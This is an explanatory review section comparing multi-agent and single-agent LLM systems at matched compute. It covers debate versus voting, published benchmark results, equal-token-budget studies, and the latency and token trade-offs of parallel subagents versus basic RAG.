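Five agents that discuss a question for two rounds make about ten model calls. Researchers have often compared such systems with one answer from a single agent, so a gain could come from the discussion or just from the extra calls. A single agent can use extra calls too, for example by answering the question many times and taking the majority answer.

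Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many separate answers cost as much as a discussion. For $K$ agents and $T$ rounds, the number is

$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

where $r$ is the share of one answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The first term counts the model calls, and the second counts the messages that agents read from one another after the first round. With five agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$, $k$ is 20, so the fair opponent for this discussion is a vote among 20 answers. A vote needs short answers that a program can match. For a longer text such as a report, the equivalent is a set of separate drafts and one more call that reads them all.

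The same paper audits nine earlier studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single answer, but in 53 of these it did no better than repeated answers from one agent. Data from Choi and colleagues shows how this can happen. Over 14 pairings of a model with a question set, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%. A majority vote on the five agents' first answers, before they read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time. The debate therefore used more computation than the vote and lowered accuracy by about three points.

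In such tests, every agent usually receives the same question and no evidence of its own. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages can't add information about the answer in that case, though they can help a model use what it already has. Agents that search different sources do have new information to share, but they have to pass it on and interpret it correctly. In a test that split the clues among debating agents, an open-weight model scored below random guessing.

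### Anthropic's research system

*How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes the system behind Claude's Research feature. A lead agent assigns parts of a question to subagents, which search at the same time. Anthropic describes search as a form of compression. Each subagent explores one aspect in its own context and passes only the most important findings to the lead agent. This keeps the lead agent's context from filling up with everything the subagents read.

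According to ZenML's summary, *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research tasks. The gain is relative, so it would raise a score of 40 to about 76. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. Arize's *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system* quotes a figure of about four times for single agents, so a typical team used almost four times as many tokens as a typical agent.

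Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the 90.2% gain could come from using more tokens. These figures don't show how well a single agent would have done with four times its usual number of tokens. But a single agent may not use that many tokens well, because its accuracy falls as its context grows. Separate contexts may have helped mainly by letting the system read more than a single agent could use.

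### Cognition's objection

In the same month, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, Yan's first principle is that agents should share the full record of their work, because a subagent that receives only a short message doesn't know the decisions behind it. The second is that every action involves unstated decisions, which can conflict. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) gives the example of a clone of the game Flappy Bird, where one agent makes the background and another makes the bird, and the two may not match in style.

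The two companies were discussing different work. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* points out that reading is easier to do in parallel than writing, and that Anthropic's subagents mostly read. If one searcher takes "the architect of museum M" to mean the original building's architect and another includes the architect of the 2009 wing, their reports will disagree, but the lead agent can compare them and search again. Two halves of a program that rest on conflicting decisions are harder to combine.

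In April 2026, Cognition partly changed its position, writing that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now works. In these systems, several agents contribute ideas but "writes stay single-threaded", meaning only one agent at a time changes the code. One such system has a separate agent review finished code. ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* reports that this reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, 58% of them severe. Cognition also allows some parallel writing. Its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) announced a coordinator that gives parts of a large task to several Devins, each on its own virtual machine, and resolves conflicts between their results.

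Anthropic's advice has become more specific too. According to the blog gu-log, a later guide from the company recommends using several agents when irrelevant material would clutter one agent's context, when parts of the work can run in parallel, or when the work needs specialists.

### Results by type of task

In Kim and colleagues' 260 experiments, the result depended heavily on the task. The table gives average success rates for eight or nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

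| Task | One agent | Team with an orchestrator | Agents that debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third assessed operations. The Minecraft tasks had no parts that agents could work on in parallel like this. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although finding the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

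On web research, the task most relevant to retrieval, the best team design solved only 2.9 percentage points more questions than a single agent, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 9.2%. When agents worked separately and a program just joined their outputs, they did about a third worse than a single agent. The models tested date from 2025, so today's search agents may gain more or less from working in teams.

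Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in teams with an orchestrator on BrowseComp-Plus. With models from all three developers, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak subagents under a strong one. A designer who can afford the strong model for only some roles might therefore use it for the searchers, although Ren and colleagues' orchestrator did well with weaker workers on a different set of tasks.

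Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. Their averages fit this threshold only loosely. A single agent solved 62.9% of the office tasks, yet debating agents did better. A single agent solved only 34.4% of the command-line tasks, but a team with an orchestrator did worse, at 27.8%. With six sets of tasks, it is hard to separate the effect of the single agent's score from that of the kind of work.

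The token figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports the same average number of reasoning tokens for every design, but about three times as many successes per thousand tokens for a single agent as for a team with an orchestrator. Their average success rates were nearly equal (46.6% and 46.3%), which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens in total. The team also took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. Some of the gain on the financial tasks may therefore come from extra computation.

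### Tests with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, for one agent and for five team designs. They start from a result in information theory. If $C$ is everything a single agent has in its context, $Y$ is the right answer, and agents produce their messages $M$ from $C$, then

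$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages can lose information that was in the context but can't add any. An agent that made perfect use of its context would therefore do at least as well as any agent that received only the messages.

The experiment used multi-hop questions and four models. The table gives the average accuracy of a single agent, a team that works through steps in order, and a team that debates.

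| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Team working in steps | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams outperformed the single agent only when the limit was 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning in any design. The single agent often used far fewer tokens than the limit allowed. At a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about half as many thinking tokens alone as in the step-by-step team.

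Real models don't make perfect use of their context, so Tran and Kiela also damaged the context. When they replaced 30% of its tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better, but at 70% the step-by-step team was clearly ahead. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. Search engines return text more like those sentences than like random tokens, so this finding counts against using a team merely to cope with noisy search results.

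However, the agents had no search tools. The inequality compares a context with messages about that context, but a team of searchers can collect more material than one agent would. A fair test for retrieval would let both designs search and measure the resources each one used.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports a test of this kind with current models, though for programming, in which agents had to build whole programs from a specification. On randomly drawn tasks, allowing subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

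The gain was larger on some hard tasks. On one, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. Lyu and colleagues found that the single agent had stopped checking its work too early. When they told it to examine the original program before writing any code and to check every behaviour before finishing, it passed 75% at a fraction of the cost of using subagents. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added only two points.

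Subagents also start with an empty context. In runs of up to 20 hours, a single agent tended to keep making small edits that achieved little. Restarting it with an empty conversation but the same code led to faster early progress, so a single agent can get some of the benefit of a fresh context without a team. But when both designs had to use their full budgets, the team often overtook the single agent late in the run, even at equal cost.

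### Five independent searches and five dependent ones

The fastest design may not be the one that uses the fewest tokens. Suppose a user asks when each of five museums opened, which takes one search per museum. Another user asks who designed museum M, who taught that architect, where the teacher studied, who founded that school, and when the founder was born. This also takes five searches, but each search after the first needs the previous answer.

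Assume that a model call and a search take ten seconds each. Each agent reads 2,000 tokens of instructions, each search returns 3,000 tokens, and a subagent's report takes 200. If we count each text once for every agent that reads it, the totals are:

| Design | Five independent searches | Five dependent searches |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one search at a time | 110 seconds, 17,000 tokens | 110 seconds, 17,000 tokens |
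| One agent, five searches at once | 30 seconds, 17,000 tokens | Impossible |
| Orchestrator and five subagents | 50 seconds, 28,000 tokens | 210 seconds, 28,000 tokens |

For the independent searches, the team takes less than half as long as a single agent that runs them one at a time, but uses about 65% more tokens. For the dependent searches, the team takes almost twice as long as the single agent, because each finding has to go back to the orchestrator before the next subagent can start.

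An agent that can send five queries in one step is faster than the team and uses fewer tokens, so independent searches alone don't justify subagents. Subagents make more sense if each museum needs ten searches, each building on the last. One agent would then collect 150,000 tokens of results in a single context. Five subagents working at the same time would each collect 30,000 and send the orchestrator a short report.

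The table assumes that the provider doesn't charge for resending the context with every call. If it charges full price, it bills 57,000 tokens on the independent task for the agent that searches one at a time but only 40,000 for the team, because each subagent's context stays short.

These times also assume that all the subagents finish together. In practice, the lead agent has to wait for the slowest one, as *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) points out. The paper also warns that redundant subagents can make the gain from working in parallel look larger than it is, so reports of a measured speedup should also give the answer quality and total number of tokens.

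*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports measurements for a related case, in which several agents attempt the same question. On BrowseComp-Plus with the model GLM-4.7-Flash, one attempt cost $0.0265 and took 565 seconds. Eight parallel attempts cost eight times as much ($0.2120) but took only about 1.5 times as long (832 seconds). Having another agent combine the results added about $0.02 and 41 seconds.

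Parallel work can even be slower than sequential work. *SquidAgent* (2026) attributes this partly to workers that each have to rediscover what a single agent would learn once. Its rule is to work in parallel only if

$$\max_i c_i + e + a < \sum_i c_i$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of subtask $i$, $e$ the cost of this repeated exploration, and $a$ the cost of making the results fit together. The left side counts only the most expensive subtask, so the rule estimates elapsed time and ignores what the other workers spend. A user who is paying by the token would need to add up all of them.

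Token counts also may not reflect how long a run takes. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens on average as multi-agent runs, but the multi-agent tasks took the longest. The two groups had different tasks, so the figures don't show which design would use fewer tokens or less time on the same work.

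### Large sources, many tools and independent checks

According to Anthropic's account, several agents suit tasks that can largely run in parallel, involve more information than fits in one context window, or use many complex tools. The evidence for tasks with many tools is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, coordination became less efficient as the number of tools grew, but debating agents did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, which had 16 tools.

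The second reason is easier to defend. If the sources don't fit in one context, a single agent has to drop or summarize some of what it reads. In a team, each agent can do this for one part of the sources in its own context. The practical limit may come well before the context window is full, because models often lose accuracy on long inputs. But if separate subagents read two architects' biographies, a comparison can fail because their reports omit details that matter only when compared with the other biography.

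Independent checking is another reason to add an agent, even when the task is small, because an agent that rereads its own work rarely notices a false premise. The check needs only one extra agent. Cognition's code reviewer follows a similar principle by starting with a clean context.

### When one search is enough

For many questions, even a single agent is more than necessary. If a user asks when museum M opens, one search for the museum's name should find the page. With the same assumptions as above, basic RAG takes 20 seconds and 5,000 tokens. An agent that first decides to search takes 30 seconds, and an orchestrator with one subagent takes 50 seconds and 7,200 tokens, but neither gives a more accurate answer.

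Basic RAG also has a predictable cost, because every question takes one search and one model call. But according to Mishra and colleagues, it searches even when it doesn't need to, can't correct a poor first query, and can't pause to request missing information. These weaknesses matter for the question about the architect's year of birth, but much less for questions whose wording is enough to find the right page.

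A system could therefore try basic RAG first and pass the question to an agent only if the model reports that the passages don't contain the answer. But the first search might return a plausible but wrong page, such as one that credits Lind with the original building, and nothing would then prompt the model to report a gap. Tang and colleagues describe the same problem for any system that decides in advance how much to search: if it searches too little, it still returns an answer, and nothing in the answer shows what it missed.
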